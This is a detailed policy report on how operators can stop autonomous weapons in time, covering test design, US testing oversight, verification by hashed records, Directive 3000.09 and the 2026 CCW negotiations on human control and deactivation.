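### Why test results do not carry over to war

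A crew that knows an error is coming will look for it. In the takeover studies, drivers responded sooner when they could anticipate the request or had practised. The difference could be much larger for a weapons crew, whose main difficulty is noticing that anything is wrong.

Testers can't wait for errors to occur naturally. If a weapon begins a wrongful attack once in 5,000 hours, collecting 300 of them would take 171 years of continuous operation. Testers therefore have to plant errors, which keeps crews more alert than they would be after months of uneventful service. Planted errors are also limited to those the testers can imagine, and few would have thought of the combination of faults that misled the crew of the Gettysburg.

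Test results may not hold in combat, because enemies adapt. The Department of Defense's directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", but its guidebook for testers acknowledges that nobody has data on how adversaries will behave in a future war, and that they conceal and mislead. The 3/*n* rule holds only if combat presents the same mix of situations as the test. If supervisors succeed 99% of the time in nine kinds of situation and 50% in the tenth, and the test covers all ten equally, the average is about 94%. An enemy who discovers the tenth kind can create it more often, which would lower the success rate toward 50%.

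Software updates are a more routine problem. The Department of Defense's directive requires further testing after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, but it also requires that the military be able to reprogram weapons rapidly. If a new version arrives every month, a 50-day trial will end after the version being tested has been replaced. Keeping the stop device separate from the targeting software helps, because the device's test results remain valid after any update that doesn't touch it. The crew's results may no longer hold, because a retrained classifier makes different mistakes, and an operator who easily spotted the old ones may miss the new ones.

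### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Live trial | The whole chain works with real radars, radios and launchers | Low failure rates, because trials are few; behaviour in real danger |
| Simulation | How a crew performs in many situations, including very dangerous ones | Whether the simulated enemy and errors resemble real ones |
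| Surprise drill | How quickly a crew notices an error it does not expect | Performance under fire |
| Fault injection (breaking something on purpose) | Whether the stop path survives a particular fault, such as a frozen computer | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Formal proof | That a stop signal disables the weapon for every input in a mathematical model | Whether the hardware matches the model, and whether anyone sends the signal |
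| Runtime monitor | Whether the link and stop device are working now | Whether the supervisor is paying attention |
| Combat log | What happened in real conditions | The success rate, unless crews also log the attacks they stopped |

Simulation is the only practical way to run large numbers of trials, and the Department of Defense's manual calls for it where conditions are rare or dangerous. But the operator has to be a real person, because a simulated operator's reaction time is set by the programmer and can't be evidence of how quickly a real one would react. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations, so a better classifier score need not mean that crews stop more of its mistakes.

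Formal proof can cover every case, which no number of trials can do. It suits a small, separate stop device, because an engineer can list every possible state of its relay, timer and receiver, but not a learned classifier, whose correct behaviour nobody has fully specified. A navy could therefore prove the properties of the stop device and use its expensive trials to test the crew.

A runtime monitor can also make the weapon wait for approval before each attack if it measures a link delay so long that a stop command would arrive too late. Like a permission that expires, this rule suits a munition searching for trucks better than a ship under missile attack, whose crew would need a way to overrule it.

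Combat logs would be the most realistic evidence if they included successful stops. A navy could require crews to report each stop and its timing, much as airlines collect reports of near misses. Investigators would still have to work out which of the stopped attacks would have been wrongful, and a crew that holds fire on an unknown aircraft may never learn what it was.

### A sample test programme

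Suppose a navy wants to test an air-defence system with an abort window of 29 seconds, like that of the fast aircraft in the worked example. It decides that no more than 5% of wrongful attacks may go unstopped, and it wants 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. The programme could run as follows:

1. Crews stand four-hour watches at their own consoles. Testers feed them a simulated air picture and physically disconnect the launchers.
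2. In half the watches, at a random moment, the testers make the system label a friendly aircraft as hostile. The other half contain no such error. Every watch includes simulated enemy missiles that the system should shoot down.
3. The navy tests four conditions: a quiet watch, a large attack, jamming, and an identification system that has failed without warning. Each of 124 crews faces an error once in each condition, in random order and weeks apart.
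4. Instruments record when the error first appears on the screen, when the crew first responds to it, when the crew sends the stop command, when the launcher receives it, and when the firing circuit opens.
5. The system passes if no more than two of the 124 stops in each condition come late or never. In addition, crews may wrongly halt fire against a real missile in no more than two of the 124 watches.

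The limit on wrongful halts matters because a crew could otherwise pass by stopping everything. Testing many crews once per condition, instead of a few crews many times, keeps the trials within each condition close to independent. The crews know they are in an exercise, but not whether a given watch contains an error. If they needed the 35 seconds assumed in the worked example, the system would fail.

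Recording all the times, not just a pass or a failure, makes the results more useful. Here are invented results for two systems in one condition:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped within 15 seconds | 90 crews | 10 crews |
| Stopped after 15 to 29 seconds | 27 crews | 113 crews |
| Stopped later, or never | 7 crews | 1 crew |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The typical crew is much faster with system A, but too many crews miss the error completely. An average calculated only from the crews that responded, like the averages in the driving studies, would favour A. The full record also lets the navy reassess both systems without a new trial if the threat changes. If faster aircraft shortened the window to 15 seconds, 114 of the 124 crews using system B would be too late.

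The programme would take 992 watches, or about 4,000 hours, and would still reject some good systems. A system that fails 1% of the time has an 87% chance of passing in any one condition, but only about a 58% chance of passing in all four. Allowing five late stops in 208 trials per condition would raise the chance of passing all four to over 90%, but would require two-thirds more trials. Many countries do not have even 124 crews. The 19 countries that own Patriot could pool their results if they trained their crews in much the same way.

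Whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable is a political judgment that depends on how often the weapon errs. If a wrongful attack begins once in 5,000 hours and supervisors miss one in 20, one attack gets past them every 100,000 hours. That would be rare on a single ship, but across 100 ships with the system always on, it would happen about every six weeks. This estimate is too low if errors are more common in the conditions where supervisors do worst.

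### Who checks inside a government

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each government reviews its own weapons, and the article does not specify a test method or require governments to publish their conclusions. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Department of Defense's directive requires legal reviews when the American military acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

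A legal review is only as reliable as the test results behind it. A supervised gun, for example, may be lawful near a shipping lane only if its crew can stop it in time. If the file records only that the gun has an override, the lawyer has to assume that the crew can do so. The contract should therefore specify how quickly the crew must be able to stop the gun. An announcement by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, of a SIPRI briefing at the UN talks in March 2026 describes procurement as the stage at which officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

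ARI wants Congress to require AI developers to demonstrate robustness, oversight and verification before they receive a contract, because a weapon's design largely determines the conditions for oversight once it is in service. An early check could rule out a weapon that lacks a separate stop path, but it could not measure how quickly crews intervene, because no crews would have been trained yet.

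In the United States, the armed services conduct operational tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included the failure of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Under the Department of Defense's directive, DOT&E approves the test plans of autonomous weapons on its oversight list and evaluates whether testing has given sufficient confidence in them.

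In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons.

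The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the testing office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The testing office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. These figures work out to about three programmes per post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and about four by January. The ratios are only a rough guide to workload because not everyone in the testing office oversees programmes.

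The letter, by two Democratic critics of the cuts, gives the earlier number of civilian posts as 126 and quotes GAO's finding that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Some officials told GAO that they now oversaw types of weapons outside their expertise. Of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, only 15 were on the oversight list in February 2026. GAO noted concerns that the services might use such routes to avoid operational testing.

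The cuts make it less likely that somebody outside the programme would insist on 992 watches when its managers wanted to skip them, though no public evidence connects the cuts to a particular faulty override. Outsiders can also see less, because by August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The directive is under revision following a presidential order of June 2026, and the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing.

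### What a foreign inspector cannot see

A government that tests its own weapons honestly still has to convince others of the results. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun's calibre, but a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one may have the same hardware. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, point out that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch.

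Inspecting the software would not prove that an override works in time, because armed forces could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. They would also regard such an inspection as far too intrusive. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself. The intervention time is even harder to inspect, because it depends on the crew's training and workload and on whether anyone is at the console.

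In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect that a state could not hide the development of powerful autonomous weapons, because it would have to test them on a large scale. They argue that national intelligence should detect any programme big enough to threaten other states' security. This is plausible for a new swarm of attack drones, but detection helps much less with Aegis or Patriot, which already have automatic modes that their owners test openly.

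### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Their alternative is to check attacks afterwards. They propose a treaty that requires a person to decide on each attack by a remotely operated weapon, and a way to prove later that someone did:

1. The control console records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
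2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a sealed device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. The console also sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs the moment of firing. This shows that the two were in contact and that the command came before the shot.
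4. Inspectors from an international organization regularly collect the codes, which reveal no military secrets.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organization asks for the full records of certain attacks, which it picks at random or because they look suspicious. If a record produces the same hash, nobody has changed it since.

Random checks could detect frequent cheating. If 5% of a state's attacks broke the rule and its records showed this, inspectors who examined 60 attacks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one attack in 1,000 broke the rule, that chance would be about 6%.

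The technology for recording attacks and hashing the records is cheap and mostly exists, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. But a matching hash proves only that a record has not changed since the hash was made, and a state could feed a false picture into the console before then. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Even a genuine record would not prove that the operator exercised judgment before pressing "approve".

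Some weapons would leave no such record. If the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, as Ukrainian investigators reported, they could not have received a code from a console. For munitions that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station beforehand, but he says the rules for these munitions still need work. He would also look for indirect signs of cheating, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that would need an unrealistic number of operators.

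The biggest gap concerns defences against incoming missiles and shells, the autonomous weapons that governments most readily accept. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt these weapons from the ban as long as someone supervises them, but they say that their records would show that a person was in the loop, not on it. Approving an attack leaves a trace, but a supervisor who lets one proceed gives no command to record, so the file looks much the same whether the supervisor agreed with the attack or failed to notice it. Video could at least show if the supervisor was absent. In 2024, Altmann still listed these weapons as a subject for further research.

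The same boxes might work better for drills than for attacks. A navy could record every surprise drill, including when the error appeared and when the crew stopped the attack, and deposit the hashes the same day. It could not later delete failed drills without leaving gaps. But the navy could still practise in secret and record only crews that were ready, so the foreign organization would have to choose the ship and the date.

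Such a scheme would need willing states, and Altmann calls political will the main problem. He suggests starting before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary that holds the codes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. Governments could also agree on limits without verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no means of verification. An override would be harder to check than a blinding laser, which is recognizable once used, because an override that works two seconds too late looks the same from outside as one that works in time.

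## What do current rules and negotiations require?

States can bind themselves to rules about overrides even if they cannot inspect one another's. A treaty already obliges attackers to stop unlawful attacks, the United States has its own policy on autonomous weapons, and the members of the CCW are discussing new international rules. It is easier to compare what these rules require by applying them to two very different weapons. One is a ship's gun that stays switched on all day and has 15 seconds to destroy an incoming missile. The other is a loitering munition that spends three hours searching a valley for enemy tanks.

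### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the principle of precaution. It requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their operations. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it proves unlawful or if the target has special protection, as hospitals do.

The article sets no deadline for cancelling an attack and does not say who must cancel it. The duty also begins only when the problem "becomes apparent". Read alone, this wording would let a commander avoid the duty by launching a munition without a camera link and so never learning of a mistake. The duty of constant care is the best argument against this reading, because a commander who gives up every means of noticing civilians can hardly claim to be taking care to spare them.

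In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, the legal scholar Tim McFarland examines how much ability to intervene the law implies people must have. No treaty in this field mentions autonomous weapons, and the law has few rules on how people must control any weapon. But its duties fall on people, who must therefore keep the practical ability to fulfil them. McFarland thinks they need enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour and surroundings, and enough power to adjust that behaviour as circumstances change.

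He concedes that armies have always tolerated some gaps. Many missiles cannot be steered after launch, and mines may lie unattended for a long time. He therefore suggests treating the requirement as risk management. The user must watch for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, and respond to them. Autonomy adds its own risks, such as complex control software, situations its developers did not prepare it for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

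Suppose, as in the earlier example of the quiet sea, that something civilian and unexpected enters the area once in 50 hours on average. The chance that this happens during a 15-second engagement is about one in 12,000, so a judgement made just before the gun fires will almost always still hold when the shells arrive. During the munition's three-hour search the chance is about 6%, which gives its user good reason to keep checking. But the gun is switched on all day, and over 24 hours the chance is 38%. The crew may be unable to stop a particular burst, but it can switch the gun off when a ferry appears. On McFarland's approach, then, the gun's crew must be able to intervene between engagements, and the munition's user must be able to do so during the search.

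The approach gives no figure for an unacceptable risk. McFarland also points out that autonomy may reduce the chance to intervene without making an unlawful result more likely, so an army could argue that a very reliable munition needs less supervision. The argument is sound if the army has evidence that the munition is that reliable in combat conditions, but such evidence is expensive to obtain.

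The Protocol does not bind Türkiye or the United States, because neither has joined it. The ICRC regards the duty to cancel or suspend attacks as part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. But Türkiye told the UN talks in September 2026 that accepting their text did not mean accepting its rules as settled customary law, according to a United Nations transcript.

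### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person in the loop, and a commander could exercise all of this judgement before activating the weapon.

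The flexible wording is reasonable because no single level of involvement would suit both the gun and the munition, but it leaves reviewers without a benchmark for deciding that a weapon falls short. The directive assigns one under secretary to oversee research that includes setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets none itself.

A more exact rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. If jamming prevents it from obtaining that input, it must stop. But the commander chooses the limits, so a three-hour search complies if the commander intended one, and a three-day search could too.

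Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Among other things, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process when there is an urgent military need.

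Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review if they target only materiel (equipment, not people). They must still undergo testing and legal review and obey the rule on time and place. The exemption covers the ship's gun, which makes sense because the gun fires only at missiles. But crewed aircraft also count as materiel, so the exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. Weapons with a well-documented history of mistaken attacks can therefore be exempt from the review in which senior officials ask about the risk to non-targets.

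Whether the loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on how its operator chooses the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. A munition that can only pursue a formation its operator selected is semi-autonomous and exempt. One that can search the valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous and needs both approvals, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. The directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if the same senior officials approve them.

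The 2023 text replaced one from 2012. Much of the language is the same, but several changes affect supervision:

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same phrase |
| Limits on an engagement | A period that matches the commander's and operator's intentions | Adds the geographic area and other constraints |
| When the weapon cannot keep to the limits | It ends the engagement or seeks operator input | The same |
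| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Defences of crewed platforms and staffed bases, if they do not select people as targets | Materiel targets only; adds networked defences and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No such rule; jamming and degraded communications appear in a list of possible causes of failure |
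| Artificial intelligence | No separate requirements | Ethical principles, including the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |

The limit on area is a clear improvement, since a weapon that stays within its time limit can still do a lot of harm in the wrong place. The new rule on lost communications is weaker than the old one. The 2012 version specified what a drone must not do when its link failed, while the 2023 version requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures but leaves them to decide what the drone should do.

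The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also harder to justify than the older one. A ship's crew may die if its gun fires too late, but the navy loses only equipment if an empty drone boat is hit. A mistaken shot could kill a pilot in either case.

### The revision, the defence bill and Anthropic

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, so a new version was due in early September. Just Security argued in July that the existing definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul.

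A revision could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still change the directive substantially. A wider exemption would take more weapons out of senior review, and a weaker rule on time and place would remove the directive's only requirement that a weapon stop by itself. A revision could also restore the 2012 rule on lost communications. The department can make any of these changes without Congress because the directive is its own policy; a deputy secretary signed the 2023 version.

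Congress could set limits that the Pentagon could not remove on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step towards this in July. The panel's rules have no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. In early December, Congress was still working on the annual defence bill.

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, though it did not object to partly autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use the models for any lawful purpose and held that a private company should not decide how the armed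 forces operate. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to defend a country. But "any lawful purpose" is a broad standard for these weapons, because American policy permits fully autonomous ones that pass review. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, although it could apply only to weapons that used Anthropic's models.

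### From "timely" deactivation to the September report

International talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a forum of the CCW's 128 member states. The GGE decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 it spent 30 days in formal meetings on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments.

A working paper published by the United Nations (2022) asked for human control that would "allow for timely intervention and deactivation". The rolling text of December 2025 also referred to weapons that could be "deactivated in a timely manner". At a consultation in January 2026, however, some participants complained that the draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

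"Timely" comes close to the condition that a stop must take effect within the abort window, but it specifies neither a time limit nor an event the stop must precede. The gun's crew could switch it off after a wrongful burst had hit an airliner, and the shutdown could still count as timely. A more useful rule would require deactivation before the next attack, or before an attack the supervisor had recognized as wrong.

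In the GGE's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the United States wanted to remove the word, and its delegate argued that the law sets no abstract time limits on how weapons operate. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the American alternative, which called for measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralize or deactivate a weapon once it no longer served its military purpose. The delegate took this from Amended Protocol II's looser rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which sets no percentages.

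That wording would do little about the munition over the valley, which would still serve its purpose while enemy tanks might be there, even if refugees had begun to use the road. The United States met part of this objection with another proposal, for feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. The effect of that proposal depends on when someone judges what is feasible. If designers leave out the receiver, nobody can feasibly recall the munition in flight, even though the designers could easily have included one. The requirement would protect civilians better if it applied to design as well as to operations.

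China proposed that developers build in "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed, and noted that some small weapons switch themselves off after losing contact. Developers would rightly make this decision at the design stage, but "as needed" leaves each of them to judge whether a weapon needs such capabilities.

The GGE adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, examines how the report describes these systems. The report describes them as combinations of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The chair told delegates that a system's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, a warship's missile system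 with an automatic mode may count as autonomous even while its crew approves every launch.

The chair also explained that the report's reference to a specific group of targets means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it chooses among them, it still counts as autonomous. The American directive makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

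Sari finds the description broad and, in places, unsettled. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third device may fire, and the combination can change from attack to attack. An inspector might then be unable to tell in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. This also complicates an override, because a stop command has to reach whichever part of the network is about to fire.

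The chair later summarized the adopted report's requirements for human involvement in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, along with measures for exercising them. He also said people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. He did not mention deactivation or a time limit. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, so the earlier drafts are a poor guide to what states accepted.

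According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed one paragraph the day before the report was adopted because neither "shall" nor "should" would work in it. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The adopted report has no treaty force, and Türkiye said it understood "must" in the text to reflect only each state's existing obligations.

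### Must people keep control throughout the operation?

The hardest argument in that last session was about what happens after activation. Ireland proposed a sentence requiring people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system", but specified in the proposal that this did not imply constant direct control.

Singapore's delegate thought that the phrase "throughout the operation of the system" in Ireland's text implied constant human control. The delegate argued that such control would contradict the idea of autonomy, and that a person could not intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. It would have accepted Ireland's text without the phrase.

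Both objections hold for a single engagement but are weaker for the whole period of operation. A crew cannot recall a shell, but it can stop the gun from firing another. Under Norway's reading, which allows for this distinction, a person must be able to apply a judgment to the weapon at the time the law requires that judgment. Norway suggested adding that this includes cases where changing circumstances require a new assessment. It pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57, which a judgment made before activation will not always satisfy.

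Finland also argued that the munition's software could abort an attack at any point. That could save lives, for example if it recognized a red cross on a vehicle's roof. But software that has mistaken an ambulance for a tank is unlikely to correct itself, so its ability to abort is a poor substitute for a way to stop the attack from outside the targeting computer.

Israel objected more fundamentally, arguing that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. In its view, the law requires an attack to comply but leaves states free to choose how to achieve that. Türkiye likewise denied that the text required constant direct control at every phase of use. This position has merit because good limits can prevent more errors than a tired supervisor would catch, but planners can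 set limits only for the surprises they expect.

At the other extreme, Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision. Pakistan put the concern more precisely by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act, since a commander can take great care and still have no power over what the weapon does next.

The ICRC took a position between these two. It told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. In its view, the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. To put this into practice, it wanted states to prohibit the weapons that are hardest to control and restrict the rest, including by limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

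China proposed a different test in a 2022 working paper, which listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: the inability of anyone to terminate the weapon's operation once it has begun, lethality, the absence of human control throughout, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to learn and evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, very few will qualify, since an army can prevent a weapon from learning by freezing its software before launch.

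The positions have different consequences for the two weapons:

| Position | Ship's gun with 15 seconds to fire | Munition searching for three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, as Norway reads it | The crew must be able to switch it off when traffic changes, but need not stop each burst | Someone must be able to call it off when circumstances require a new judgement |
| Singapore and Finland | Automatic fire is acceptable | Singapore's argument from speed does not apply; Finland would let the software do the aborting |
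| Israel and Türkiye | Limits set beforehand can be enough | Limits set beforehand can be enough here too |
| Sri Lanka | Needs real-time control, which 15 seconds barely allow | Needs a working link throughout |
| ICRC | Acceptable with tight limits on targets, place, time and number of attacks | Tanks are suitable targets, but the user must be able to foresee and limit the effects for all three hours |
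| United States | Commanders must assess and limit civilian harm; intervention where feasible | The same, so jamming may excuse a failure to intervene |
| China's 2022 criterion | Acceptable, because the crew can switch it off | Counts against the munition if nothing can stop it, but may not be enough to make it unacceptable |

Only a strict reading of Sri Lanka's position would rule out the gun, although the main practical objection to Ireland's text concerned air defence. The important disagreement is over the munition, especially what it may do after losing contact. Israel's position would allow it to continue for the rest of the three hours if the planners had set suitable limits, whereas Ireland's would require that someone still be able to stop it. A short permission that expires unless renewed would nearly meet Ireland's requirement, even under jamming.

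States also disagreed over whether the measures in the draft were obligations or a list of options. The ICRC called them a minimum that must apply to every autonomous weapon. It pointed out that they set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration, and often required only that a user be able to limit the weapon. Israel, Finland and Australia regarded them as examples to use where circumstances call for them. China went further and wanted to drop the limits on scale, duration and area, leaving only those on the types of targets.

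One of those measures was a cap on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The chair deleted it, and supporters of the deletion thought the general word "scale" covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore the cap. Norway called a cap that requires renewed authorization a very practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended. The three had the better argument, because "scale" is too vague to set a clear limit, while a crew can programme a number into a weapon and an investigator can check it afterwards.

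Belgium pointed out another gap in the draft, which allowed a weapon to make substantial changes to its mission if "a human" authorized them. That person could be an employee of the manufacturer, so Belgium wanted the text to specify someone operating the system. An approval from an office far from the fighting might satisfy the draft's wording without adding any information about who was on the road.

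### The Review Conference and the case for a treaty

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Before the final session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Midway through the conference, it reported a figure of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That headline slightly simplifies the count, since JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

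Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, led the push for a legally binding protocol. On 18 November the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But the conference works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the powers opposing a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

According to JURIST, the delegates settled on 21 November for a mandate under which the GGE will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Ziegler (2026) also takes the less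 hopeful view in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

Both sides have grounds for their assessment. The new mandate calls for an instrument, whereas the previous one called only for "elements" of one. But Austria warned in September that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes. The states that blocked a treaty mandate can also block a binding text in 2028.

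Campaigners argue that existing law leaves too much open. Human Rights Watch's *Opening statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), addressed to an Irish parliamentary committee, says that machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot read cues such as tone of voice and body language as people can. It also argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage in a fast-changing situation requires human judgment. These objections are strongest for weapons that target people and hardly apply to the gun, which targets missiles. They apply more to the munition than to the gun, because the munition may encounter a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

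A binding text could also make the safeguards legal obligations and help states interpret them consistently. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE in *Box IV* (2026) to delete a phrase that placed one group of measures outside states' legal obligations, so that those measures could become law. Austria argued that without common rules, each government will develop its own interpretation. The dispute over "throughout the operation of the system" supports Austria's argument, since Israel and Norway both claim to be applying existing law to the same munition but reach different conclusions.

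Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that human control matters, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Both positions are somewhat persuasive for weapons that armed forces have supervised for decades, where a badly drafted rule could prevent a ship from using its defences. They are much less persuasive for a munition that has no receiver and so cannot take commands after launch, because a state that chooses its own method of control can decide that programming the munition before launch is enough.

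States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Russia calls a move to another forum counterproductive. A treaty without the major military powers would not bind the armies with the most advanced autonomous weapons, but it could include rules that the CCW's consensus requirement has so far blocked, such as a maximum time without contact or a cap on attacks. Manufacturers that had to fit a receiver and a timer to weapons sold to treaty members might also find it cheaper to fit them for all customers.
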